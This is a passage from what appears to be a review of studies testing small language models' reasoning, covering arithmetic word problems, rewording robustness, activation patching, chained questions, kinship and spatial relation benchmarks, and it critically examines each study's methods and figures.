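| Mistral 7B | new, same length | 33.3% | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 100 to 1,000 | 37.5% | 25.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 to 10 million | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | new, same length | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 to 1,000 | 7.8% | 3.8% |
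| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 to 10 million | 9.9% | 16.4% |

The last column rises, as expected from the tests on bare sums. The rise in wrong methods is more surprising, because the right method doesn't depend on the numbers. Large numbers seem to make these models worse at reading or planning as well as at arithmetic. But the models rarely lack the method altogether. With the largest numbers, Mistral 7B used a correct method on 50 of 100 problems in one sampled attempt, and on 95 of them at least once in 48 attempts. Some of that increase may be luck, since the model had 48 chances to hit on the right method.

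Shrestha and colleagues also retested models on the sums they had got wrong inside word problems, this time without the story. Their table doesn't make clear whether it counts the sums solved or those still missed, but on either reading Mistral 7B solved at least a fifth and Qwen2.5-7B at least a third. They conclude that the surrounding story makes arithmetic harder. The evidence for this is weak because the test included only sums that the model had already missed once, and some of those would probably come out right on any second attempt. Yan and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen2.5-7B, which added more accurately inside a short story than on bare sums.

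### Changing names and number formats

A model that understands a problem should also solve a reworded version with the same answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) paired 677 GSM8K problems with reworded versions. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of the numbers in the other 336, so that "$5" became "5 dollars" and "60%" became "60 percent". The models wrote solutions with greedy decoding. A pair counts as a flip if the model gets the original right and the reworded version wrong.

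| Model (instruction-tuned) | Names changed | Number format changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These are percentages of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong, so the share of right answers lost is higher. If a model solved 80 of 100 originals and flipped on 29 of those, it lost 36% of its right answers.

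On the other hand, an unreliable model will sometimes flip from right to wrong by chance, just as it often gets a sum right in one order and wrong in the other. If it has probability p of solving a problem in each wording, it flips with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The flip rates for names are near or below this limit, so general unreliability could explain much of them, though Mistral 7B would need about a 50% chance of solving nearly every problem. Counting flips from wrong to right as well would have shown how much the new names lowered the scores. The flip rates for number formats are far above 25%, so the new format must have lowered the scores.

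It is less clear that the new format damaged the models' reasoning. A flip rate of 63.1% means that Mistral 7B solved at least 63.1% of the originals in that group and at most 36.9% of the reworded versions, a large drop for replacing a dollar sign with the word "dollars". One possible cause is the scoring, since a model that reads "5 dollars" may be more likely to end with "18 dollars" than with "18", and a program that expects a bare number could mark that wrong. Cheng and colleagues removed units before comparing answers. Han and colleagues mention only that the model had to put its answer after a marker. Their test also doesn't separate errors of method from errors of calculation.

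Other studies also find that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt is changed. In *Brittlebench* (2026), the average loss on six multiple-choice benchmarks ranged from under 1% to about 16% for an 8B Qwen model, and from zero to about 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the type of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of change at increasing strength to 100 GSM8K problems. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording but did badly on questions with an impossible premise. Earlier tests on the same problems mostly reported one loss for one kind of change, such as a drop of over 30% from reordering the sentences or of up to 65% from adding a clause. Such a figure is of little use for predicting how a model will respond to a different change.

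### Swapping activations between the two wordings

Han and colleagues then looked for where in each model the reworded problem went wrong. They first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer's activations to get the token the model would predict if it stopped there. For each pair, they recorded the first layer at which the two wordings led to different predictions. On average, this happened only two or three layers earlier when the answer flipped than when it didn't. The average was layer 9.1 for flipped pairs and 11.6 for the others in Mistral 7B, 13.0 and 14.7 in Llama 3 8B, and 17.2 and 19.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

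The main experiment swapped activations, a technique usually called activation patching. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original problem, which it solves, and store its activations at every layer.
2. Run it on the reworded problem, which it gets wrong.
3. Run the reworded problem again, but at one layer replace the activations of the tokens that differ with the stored ones.
4. Check whether the right answer returns, and repeat for each layer.

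If a swap at a particular layer restores the answer, that layer carried the information that the rewording had damaged. The researchers tried this on 60 flipped problems per model and restored the answer in 43 for Llama 3 8B, 3 for Mistral 7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They call the failures "localized" in Llama, "distributed" in Mistral and "entangled" in Qwen.

Another of their experiments makes me less sure of this picture.

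They switched off one part of one layer at a time, either its attention (which moves information between tokens) or its feed-forward part (which processes each token separately), and counted a problem as recovered if doing so at any layer brought back the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off attention recovered 24 of the 60 problems, and switching off the feed-forward part recovered 29. Removing information therefore restored answers that supplying the correct information had not. This would be expected if the wrong answers were unstable and any disturbance could correct some of them. In Llama 3 8B, switching off attention worked at nearly six different layers per problem on average, which fits poorly with the errors coming from a single damaged spot.

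The repairs had small effects. One method adds a constant correction to the activations, equal to the average difference between the original and reworded runs. It fixed 27 of 222 flipped problems in Llama 3 8B (12.2%), 14 of 195 in Qwen2.5-7B (7.2%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral 7B (5.2%). Retraining three selected layers did about as well, fixing 25, 14 and 15 problems. Editing Qwen's parameters directly made results slightly worse, and most of the edited model's replies were malformed.

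Han and colleagues interpret the order of these results as confirming that localized failures are easier to repair. But Llama's lead over Qwen is small enough to be due to chance, and each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the three models could explain the order. In practice, the more important result is that nearly nine in ten failures remained even in the best case.

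### Making one answer an input to the next question

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined GSM8K questions in pairs, so that the answer to the first, X, is a number in the second. In the first question of one pair, there are 27 unicorns, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. X is the number of female Scottish unicorns, which is 6. In the second question, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches and is a quarter of the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

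The researchers made 1,200 pairs. They tested each model on the first questions alone, on the second questions alone with the number filled in, and on the pairs, using eight solved examples and greedy decoding. If a model gets a share S₁ of the first questions right and S₂ of the second, and errors on the two are independent, it should solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. The reasoning gap is the difference between this and its actual score on the pairs:

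Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

For example, a model that solves 80% of the first questions and 75% of the second should solve 60% of the pairs. If it solves 40%, its gap is −20 points. The researchers usually omit the minus sign, as in this table.

| Smaller model | Gap | Larger model in the same family | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.5 | Llama 3 70B | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.3 | Gemma 2 27B | 18 |
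| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 2.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | 14 | – | – |
| NuminaMath 7B | 12.1 | – | – |

The last three small models still have large gaps despite extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves over 80% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition questions, but fewer than 60% of the paired school problems. Instruction tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score by 25.1 points on single questions but by only 12.6 on pairs, which is less than expected. For example, a model that improves from 50% to 75% on single questions should improve from 25% to 56% on pairs. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that developers tune small models heavily towards GSM8K-style questions.

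The formula helps separate arithmetic errors from reading errors. A model that is bad at arithmetic also loses points on the single questions, so S₁ × S₂ already accounts for that weakness. The gap therefore measures a failure that appears only when the questions are joined. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the gap, because most models did about equally well on the original questions and on versions with a changed number.

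Part of the gap comes from the first question, which some models solved less often when a second question followed. The researchers found that these models overlooked details such as "each" or "per month". Even when models solved the first question correctly, they did worse on the second than when it was asked alone. Placing an unrelated question before the second did little harm, so the trouble lies in using the earlier answer rather than the longer prompt.

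Writing a program instead of prose raised scores on the chained pairs by a relative 149% for Mistral 7B, 74% for Gemma 2 9B and 69% for Llama 3 8B. In the programs, one function solves the first question and a second function calls it, so the improvement could come from the computer doing the arithmetic or from it carrying the first answer into the second question. The test also can't distinguish difficulty with two-step reasoning from difficulty with the unusual instruction to let X be the answer to the first question.

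These models are all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o's gap was already only 1.1 points, and 7B-class models have since become much better at single questions. Based on its GSM8K score, the base version of Qwen3-8B would be expected to get about 71% on pairs, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows that a high score on single questions doesn't guarantee this.

### Asking thousands of versions to find rare failures

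When a model solves 99.9% of questions of a certain kind, an ordinary benchmark is too small to show which ones it fails. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine templates based on GSM8K and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names, objects and numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two other models that do nearly perfectly on such questions.

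To separate lasting errors from random slips, the researchers stored 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each version, drew K of them at random and took a majority vote. They counted the version as a failure if the most common answer was wrong or the vote was tied. The table shows the model's estimated failure rates for K = 4 and K = 16.

| Subject of the template | Vote of 4 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|
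| Fish and the remoras attached to it | 0.150% | 0.061% |
| Fog crossing a city | 0.179% | 0.022% |
| Rolling a many-sided die | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| Students' hobbies | 4.36% | 0.93% |
| Popcorn popping at changing speeds | 7.79% | 4.47% |
| Sugar and water in a drink | 0.295% | 0.020% |
| Fruit harvested in a year | 0.440% | 0.308% |
| Coloured juggling balls | 0.228% | 0.114% |
| Eggs that don't fit on trays | 0.020% | none found |

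Kim and colleagues describe all of these error rates as well below 1%, which is wrong for the die and popcorn templates. A larger vote cut the failures on the sugar template by a factor of about 15, so most of those were slips. On the harvest template it removed less than a third of the failures, so the model kept giving wrong answers to the same versions.

Measuring very small failure rates by drawing versions at random takes a great many questions. To measure a failure rate p with standard error ε, a tester needs about p/ε² questions. If p is one in 100,000 and the tester wants an error of a tenth of that, the number is 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)², or ten million. Kim and colleagues reduced it with the cross-entropy method, which learns where the failures are:

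1. Draw versions at random and find those that the model gets wrong.
2. Raise the probability of drawing the names and numbers that occur in the failures.
3. Repeat this ten times, then mix in some purely random draws so that no version becomes impossible.
4. Draw the final sample and give each failure a weight to correct for the biased sampling.

The weight is the version's original probability divided by its new one. In the sugar template, for instance, the number of cups of water is between 1 and 15, so each value originally has probability 1/15. If the method learns to draw the value 1 half the time, each failure with that value counts as (1/15)/(1/2), or 2/15 of a failure. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a vote of 16, the method needed between 1.2 and 17 times fewer questions than random sampling for the same precision. The reduction depends on how tightly the failures cluster, so the method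 helps little when they are spread out.

The failures clustered. In the sugar template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures had a ratio with exactly one cup of water. Many of its other persistent errors were simple arithmetic mistakes. In the harvest template, it gave 15 × 47 as 655 in four of seven printed solutions, 695 in two, and the correct 705 in one. It repeatedly calculated 319 ÷ 1,276 as about 0.247 instead of exactly 0.25. In one hobbies problem, it added 4, 6 and 60 and got 64, 66 or 60 instead of 70.

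In the fog template, the model often picks a method that needs a multiplication it usually gets wrong. The fog takes 33 minutes to cover four miles, and the city is 28 miles across. Two of eight solutions divided the city into seven four-mile stretches and multiplied by 33, which gives the correct answer of 231. The other six worked out 8.25 minutes per mile and had to multiply that by 28. Five of them got 229.5, and the sixth got 231 by breaking the multiplication into smaller steps. Both methods are valid, so a grader who checked only the reasoning would accept all eight solutions.

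The sugar errors are at least partly reading failures. The question gives the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water as 15 to 1 and a combined total of 736, so the answer is 15/16 of 736, or 690. In three of the four printed solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 16 teaspoons per cup (an American cup holds 48) and answered 360. The question is partly at fault because it adds teaspoons to cups as if they were the same unit, and converting them is reasonable to try.

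The design is very good at finding repeatable failures within its templates, but it has only nine, each a single sentence pattern. It doesn't show how often a model fails on school problems in general. The votes also make the model look more reliable than it would be for someone who asks once.

### Grading the written steps

The tests so far measure only whether a model's answers are correct. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, also graded the steps in 10,734 solutions by Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from GSM8K, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and ARC (school science).

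Other language models graded each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. The Reasoning Integrity Score is the average over the steps, and a solution counts as flawed if it scores below 0.8. Advani tried cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose this one as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms. The table gives the share of correct answers whose working was flawed by this measure.

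| Model | GSM8K | ARC | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.3% | 45.8% | 60.5% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 47.0% | 59.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7% | 61.4% | 83.8% | 69.3% |

The 50% to 69% range is for the averages. On the word problems alone the range is 44% to 63%, which is still high. An ARC science question has only a few possible answers, so a model can guess correctly after poor reasoning. The answer to a GSM8K problem can be any number, so a wrong step should usually lead to a wrong answer. Advani's opening example needs two errors that cancel. Asked for 15% of 80, the model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12, although 80 × 0.2 is 16. It is hard to believe that errors cancel like this in more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's correct solutions.

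The cutoff explains part of the high rate. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes. Rejecting one step is therefore enough to fail any solution of four or fewer steps. A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would fail about 19% of perfect four-step solutions, and one that wrongly rejects 10% would fail about 34%. Advani suggests that Qwen2.5-7B has the highest rate because it writes longer solutions with more chances for error, but a single error lowers the average score less in a longer solution.

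The result depends heavily on the graders, and the description of them is inconsistent. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the three-point scale. The supplement lists DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a prompt that asks for "Yes" or "No". The two parts also differ on whether the tested models used greedy decoding. The graders' agreement on 500 steps was 0.657 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.657 corresponds to about 83%, so two graders would disagree on roughly one step in six. Agreement also doesn't show that the graders are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

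The yes-or-no prompt asks whether a step is "fully and correctly supported" by a context. According to the supplement, the GSM8K context in the retrieval experiment came from a breakdown of the correct solution. If the graders saw the same breakdown, they may have rejected valid steps that followed a different route, such as working out the fog's speed per mile when the breakdown divides the city into stretches. This would also help explain why the strongest of the three models looks worst.

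Advani's advice to add retrieved context to small models' prompts is less useful for word problems, because the context tested on GSM8K was the same breakdown of the problem's own solution, which nobody has for a new problem. Adding it improved the step scores by 0.23 to 0.43 standard deviations. Asking the models to criticise or verify their own steps slightly lowered the scores on average. That finding is more practical for people writing prompts for small models, though it depends on the same graders.

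Of the flawed steps, 60.3% had errors in calculation or in applying facts, 25.2% contained invented information and 14.3% drew an invalid conclusion. These figures cover all three sets of questions, so they don't show the balance between arithmetic and reading errors on word problems alone. To measure how many correct answers rest on false arithmetic without relying on a judge's opinion, testers could extract every equation from the solutions and check it with a program. The check would catch errors that cancel out and accept valid but unusual methods.

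## Tests of chained family, spatial and order relations

Word problems test both reading and arithmetic, while relation chains require almost no arithmetic. The facts in a relation chain also stay the same throughout, unlike the values in state-tracking problems.

### One family chain, step by step

Suppose Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is Carl's brother, and Carl is Dina's father. How is Ann related to Dina? The three facts combine in two steps:

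1. Ann is the mother of Bob, who is Carl's brother, so Ann is Carl's mother.
2. Ann is the mother of Carl, who is Dina's father, so Ann is Dina's grandmother.

The second step always holds, but the first assumes that Bob and Carl have the same mother. If they are half-brothers who share only a father, Ann is Bob's mother but not Carl's, and Dina is not her granddaughter. Starting from the other end requires the same assumption, because Bob is Dina's uncle, and an uncle's mother is not always a grandmother.

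Testers collect such steps in a composition table, which gives the relation that follows from any two others. The small table below covers three different people, A, B and C, and each cell shows what A is to C.

| | B is C's parent | B is C's brother or sister | B is C's child | B is C's husband or wife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is B's mother | grandmother | mother* | wife* | mother-in-law |
| A is B's sister | aunt | sister* | daughter* | sister-in-law |
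| A is B's daughter | sister* | niece | granddaughter | daughter* |

An asterisk marks a result that half-siblings, stepchildren or unmarried parents can break. Half of the cells have one.

### CLUTRR and its conventions

The best-known test is CLUTRR (Sinha et al., 2019), a set of short family stories written by crowd workers, where the answer is one of 22 kinship labels. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani et al., 2024) uses a version with chains of two to four relations in the training stories and two to ten in the 1,049 test stories. The longer chains test whether a model has learned the rules for combining relations, which it can apply any number of times. A model that has learned only the surface patterns of short stories should fail on long ones.

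CLUTRR's labels follow its rules, so they share those rules' hidden assumptions. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 4,361 CLUTRR questions with chains of two to eight facts. About 47% involve a combination of relations, such as the child of a grandparent, that could also describe a step-relation or a relation by marriage. Only 330 have a label that would be correct in any real family, and all of those have two-fact chains.

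These conventions can change a score substantially. On a subset of 264 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning answered 91.7% correctly in the main comparison. Its score fell to 44.7% when the prompt also let it reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, and rose to 89.0% when the benchmark's rules were added to that prompt. GPT-5 can evidently chain the relations, so the low score most likely came from declining questions whose answers would be uncertain in real families. CLUTRR therefore sometimes marks a reasonable reading of the facts as wrong.

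### Scores of small models

Jwa and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and LG's EXAONE-3.5-7.8B. The models ran with 4-bit weights and greedy decoding. The prompt asked for exactly one label, so these are direct answers. It listed each fact as a plain sentence, so the models did not have to extract facts from a longer text. The models averaged 53.0% accuracy. Random guessing among the 22 labels would score 4.5%, and a program that applied the benchmark's rules scored 99.2%.

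Small models do worse on the human-written stories. Mohsenvand (2026) reports 33.3% for an open 7B model in *Attention at Absolute Zero*. The table compares this with scores Zhang and colleagues measured on larger models.

| Model | Method | CLUTRR stories |
|---|---|---|
| Open 7B model | alone | 33.3% |
| Open 7B model | with an added chaining layer | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | question only | 24.2% |
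| Llama 3 70B | chain of thought with solved examples | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | relations passed to a logic program | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | question only | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | chain of thought with solved examples | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | relations passed to a logic program | 67.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | question only | 73.2% |

Mohsenvand's added layer combines the relations, while the language model's own parameters stay frozen. The layer keeps a record for every pair of people. For Ann and Dina, it checks every third person to see whether Ann's relation to that person and that person's relation to Dina combine into a relation between the two. Each round of checks can double the chain length covered, so four rounds are enough for sixteen relations. Mohsenvand stresses that the result beats Llama 3 70B, a model ten times the size. But the small system learned from CLUTRR's answers,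 including the benchmark's conventions, while Llama 3 70B received only a prompt.

Long contexts are also hard for the 7B model. Mohsenvand generated lists of statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked yes-or-no questions about whether one person is another's ancestor. With 1,000 statements, the 7B model alone was right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance if half the correct answers were "yes". The added layer, trained on lists of at most 16 statements, answered every question correctly. Longer lists contain more irrelevant people and can contain longer chains, so the result does not show which of these caused the model's errors.

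The effect of length alone is clearer in StepGame, a spatial test in which sentences place one object above, below or beside another. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 questions at each of three lengths. With chain of thought, Llama 3 70B scored 60.0% on three steps, 50.6% on four and 31.6% on ten. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the three-step score would imply 50.6% on four steps, as observed, but 18% on ten. The actual ten-step score may be higher because errors can cancel, as when a wrong step left offsets a wrong step right. The smallest open model in the study has 70 billion parameters, so the accuracy of a 7B-class model would probably fall faster with length.

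### Extracting the relations before reasoning

Zhang and colleagues call their method Path-of-Thoughts. It divides the work into three stages:

1. A language model reads the story once and lists every relation in a fixed format, along with the two people in the question.
2. An ordinary search program finds every path of relations that connects those two people.
3. A language model, or a logic program with the composition rules, works out the answer from each path separately.

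The search in stage 2 matters most when a language model does the final reasoning. Without it, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.9% to 50.7% on CLUTRR and from 48.7% to 38.8% on ten-step StepGame questions. When the logic program did the final reasoning, removing the search changed the scores by half a point or less. The scoring is lenient because the method may return several relations, and an answer counts as correct if any of them matches.

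Errors in stage 1 carry over into the later stages. When GPT-4 Turbo extracted the relations from stories of 20 sentences, it got every relation right in 74.1% of stories with a plain prompt and 95.9% with the researchers' detailed prompt. The researchers also simulated extraction errors on CLUTRR and found that the search made the logic program more robust. However, they flipped and replaced only relations that were off the path to the answer. A flipped relation on the path would still produce a wrong answer unless a second path connected the same people.

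Jwa and colleagues selected the facts for small models with a program that finds the shortest chain of facts from which the rules yield an answer. The seven models' mean score rose from 53.0% with all the facts to 56.3% with only the selected ones. Six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gained between 2.1 and 5.2 points. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B lost 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. The gains are small partly because the stories contain few unnecessary facts. Prompts were 161 to 187 tokens long whichever facts they included.

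The order of the facts had a larger effect. Shuffling the selected facts, which had been in chain order, lowered scores by 5 to 25 points. Models lost 19% to 56% of their accuracy when two irrelevant facts about people on the chain were added, though the prompt in that experiment allowed them to decline, so part of the loss may be refusals. When Jwa and colleagues used a simpler selection method, picking the facts worded most like the question, the average score dropped to 43.2%, because those facts were enough to answer only 47.9% of the questions. Selecting facts for a 7B-class model therefore helps only if the selection keeps the whole chain, and listing them in chain order helps at least as much.

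### Answering without the needed fact

Jwa and colleagues also deleted a necessary fact and told the models they could reply that the facts were insufficient. On the 330 questions that real families cannot make ambiguous, Llama 3.1 8B still named a relation 68% of the time and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B 64%. Without help, the three largest models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, mostly declined to name one.

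These questions chain two facts, such as Ann to Bob and Bob to Carl. Deleting one fact leaves a single sentence that doesn't mention one of the two people in the question, yet the small models still answered about two thirds of such questions. A program that checks whether the rules yield an answer catches these cases, but it needs a clean list of facts and a full set of rules, which a user with ordinary text doesn't have.

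False facts were as damaging as missing ones. The researchers added statements that contradicted the given facts, such as "Sam is Mia's parent" after "Mia is Sam's sister". One such contradiction reduced the open models' accuracy by 32% to 42%, and few of them reported the conflict even when the prompt gave that as an option.

### Alice's brother and his sisters

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. If she has N brothers and M sisters, each brother has M + 1 sisters. The problem assumes that all the children share both parents. Half-siblings would make the answer unreliable, as they do for the chain from Ann to Dina.

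In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of this problem to dozens of models, mostly from 2023 to early 2025. They asked each version at least 30 times per prompt at temperature 0.1.

| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
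| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4o answered correctly 58.9% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, averaged over the problem versions and the prompts that let models show their working. Llama 3 8B scored close to zero, as did many far larger models. In a ranking that also includes the prompt asking for only the answer, Llama 2 7B came sixth with under 15%, ahead of Llama 3 70B, but this is hardly a sign of skill in the older and weaker model. Low-scoring models sometimes reached the right number through mistakes that cancelled out, and the researchers corrected these cases by hand.

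Three control problems kept the opening sentence and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that failed the original did well on all three controls. The last control is the most informative because its answer and arithmetic are the same as in the original. A model that passes it can count Alice among the girls, so its failure on the original must come later, when it has to work out the family relations from the brother's side. The first control is weaker because a model can pass it by repeating the number of brothers.

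Nezhurina and colleagues rely most on the variation between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on version 4 and almost always wrong on version 3. They argue that the versions differ only in their numbers, so a model that understood the problem would do equally well on all four. The swings are too large to be chance, but the versions also differ in wording. Versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first, and two of the versions have a singular noun. At temperature 0.1, repeated trials mostly produce the same reply, so the test is closer to four questions than to hundreds. Version 3 is also flawed because adding the two given numbers happens to give the right answer.

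Training on a problem can hide the weakness. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the original problem. Its accuracy rose from nearly zero to nearly perfect on most versions, and it also solved them with Bob in Alice's place. It still did poorly on a similar problem, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem, showed the same pattern. The problem has been public since 2024, so a newer model's success on the original wording is weak evidence that it has overcome the weakness.

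For reasoning models, the researchers therefore used less familiar problems. One replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends who are all friends with one another, which also removes the ambiguity about parents. The table compares scores on six versions of this problem with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
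| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The correct answers are whole numbers from 2 to 7, so random guessing within that range would score 16.7%, better than any of the three small models. Yet all three solve about nine in ten competition problems. Model size doesn't fully explain the results, since the distilled Qwen 32B and s1.1 32B both come from Qwen2.5 models of the same size but ranked at opposite ends of the table.

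### Composition of spatial and temporal relations

The family table gives one result for each pair of relations, but in other domains two facts may leave several possibilities open. Suppose town A touches town B from the outside and forest C partly overlaps B. The forest may be separate from A, touch it, partly overlap it or cover it, but it can't lie inside A because part of it is in B. If the forest also partly overlaps a district D that lies inside A, then some of the forest is in A, so the two can't be separate or merely touch. Some of D is outside the forest, so the forest can't cover A. Combining the path from A to C through B with the path through D therefore leaves only one possible relation, in which the forest partly overlaps A.

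Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) tested models on problems of this type in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*. One set of problems uses eight relations between regions, and the other uses thirteen between time intervals, such as "before" or "ends when the other begins". They varied the number of steps in each path, up to ten, and the number of paths to combine, up to four. The prompt included the complete composition table, so solving the problems required no prior knowledge of geometry.

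Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B did little better than guessing except on the simplest problems, those with at most two paths and four steps. Five solved examples improved Gemma 2 9B's results on single paths. The format put these models at a disadvantage because relations were given as numeric codes and the answer had to be a single integer with no working, and a nine-step chain is hard to combine in one direct answer.

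Reasoning models could write out their working. The table compares OpenAI's o3-mini with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B, on 50 questions per cell.

| Paths | Steps | o3-mini, regions | Qwen 7B, regions | o3-mini, time | Qwen 7B, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 8% | 78% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 68% | 12% | 56% | 4% |
| 2 | 9 | 48% | 6% | 44% | 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 56% | 12% | 34% | 4% |
| 3 | 9 | 30% | 12% | 30% | 4% |
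| 4 | 8 | 44% | 10% | 36% | 4% |
| Guessing | | 12.5% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

o3-mini could follow the table for nine steps on a single path but struggled when it had to combine paths. The 7B model was at the level of guessing almost everywhere. Its score of 6% on 50 questions is three right answers, which is not meaningfully different from the six or so that guessing would give, although Khalid and colleagues describe some of its scores as below chance. Its one clear success was a score of 20% on single chains of time intervals.

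In their written working, the distilled Qwen models mentioned only a fraction of the paths in most problems, even when they had room to write more, and Qwen 7B wrote less as the number of paths grew. The researchers suggest that the model recognises its limits and gives up early. A simpler explanation fits the data equally well, which is that the model settles on the first path or two it finds and never looks for the others.

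Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of short problems raised scores considerably, but much of the gain came from a shortcut. If all but one of the relations on a path are "equal to", the remaining relation is the answer, so the model doesn't need to compose relations. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B recognised all ten cases in which two regions were equal and none of the 17 in which one lay strictly inside the other. A breakdown by correct answer is useful in tests with few possible answers because an average score would not show this difference.

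### Order of facts, distance and filler

In *ReCogLab*, Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) built a generator that can vary one feature of a relation problem at a time. Its questions cover comparisons of age, size and weight, friendships in a social network, and statements about groups. Of the models they tested, Gemma 9B is the closest to the 7B class. They tried several prompts on each model and kept the one that worked best on 50 practice questions. This gives each model a prompt that suits it, but two models in the same chart may have answered in different formats.

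Sentence order mattered here, as it did for the family facts. Almost every model did better when the sentences followed the chain than when they were shuffled. In a text that says A is older than B, B is older than C and C is older than D, for example, neighbouring sentences share a person. The exact reverse order also beat a random one, which suggests that the models benefit from having the next link nearby and don't need to read in the direction of the chain.

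Accuracy also depends on the number of links between the two people in the question. When the text stated the answer directly, models found it in texts of almost any length. In networks of ten people, most models were accurate however many links separated the two. In larger networks, they answered reliably only up to about six links.

Liu and colleagues then lengthened the text with more people and friendships, irrelevant details about the people already there, or lines from old novels. All three additions lowered accuracy, but extra people lowered it far more than the same number of tokens of filler. The number of competing links therefore seems to hurt accuracy more than the length of the text does.

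World knowledge also interferes. Models did better when the stated facts matched reality, such as whales being larger than minnows, and worse when the text reversed them. Some models scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions about the reversed facts, so they must often have answered from world knowledge instead of the text. Scores fell in between when random strings replaced the animal names. When the text did not settle the question and the correct answer was "unknown", many models tended to answer "yes". This bias also inflates scores on any test with too many "yes" items.

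### Four kinds of error

A wrong answer about Ann and Dina can arise in at least four ways.

| Error | Example | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misread relation | takes Bob for Carl's father | great-grandmother |
| Wrong composition | has the right facts but combines "mother of a father" wrongly | aunt |
| Lost person | stops at Carl and never reaches Dina | mother |
| Reversed direction | states what Dina is to Ann | granddaughter |

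The answer alone often doesn't show which error the model made. A model that misread Carl as Dina's brother would also answer "mother." To separate the causes, a test has to remove one of them or examine the intermediate steps.

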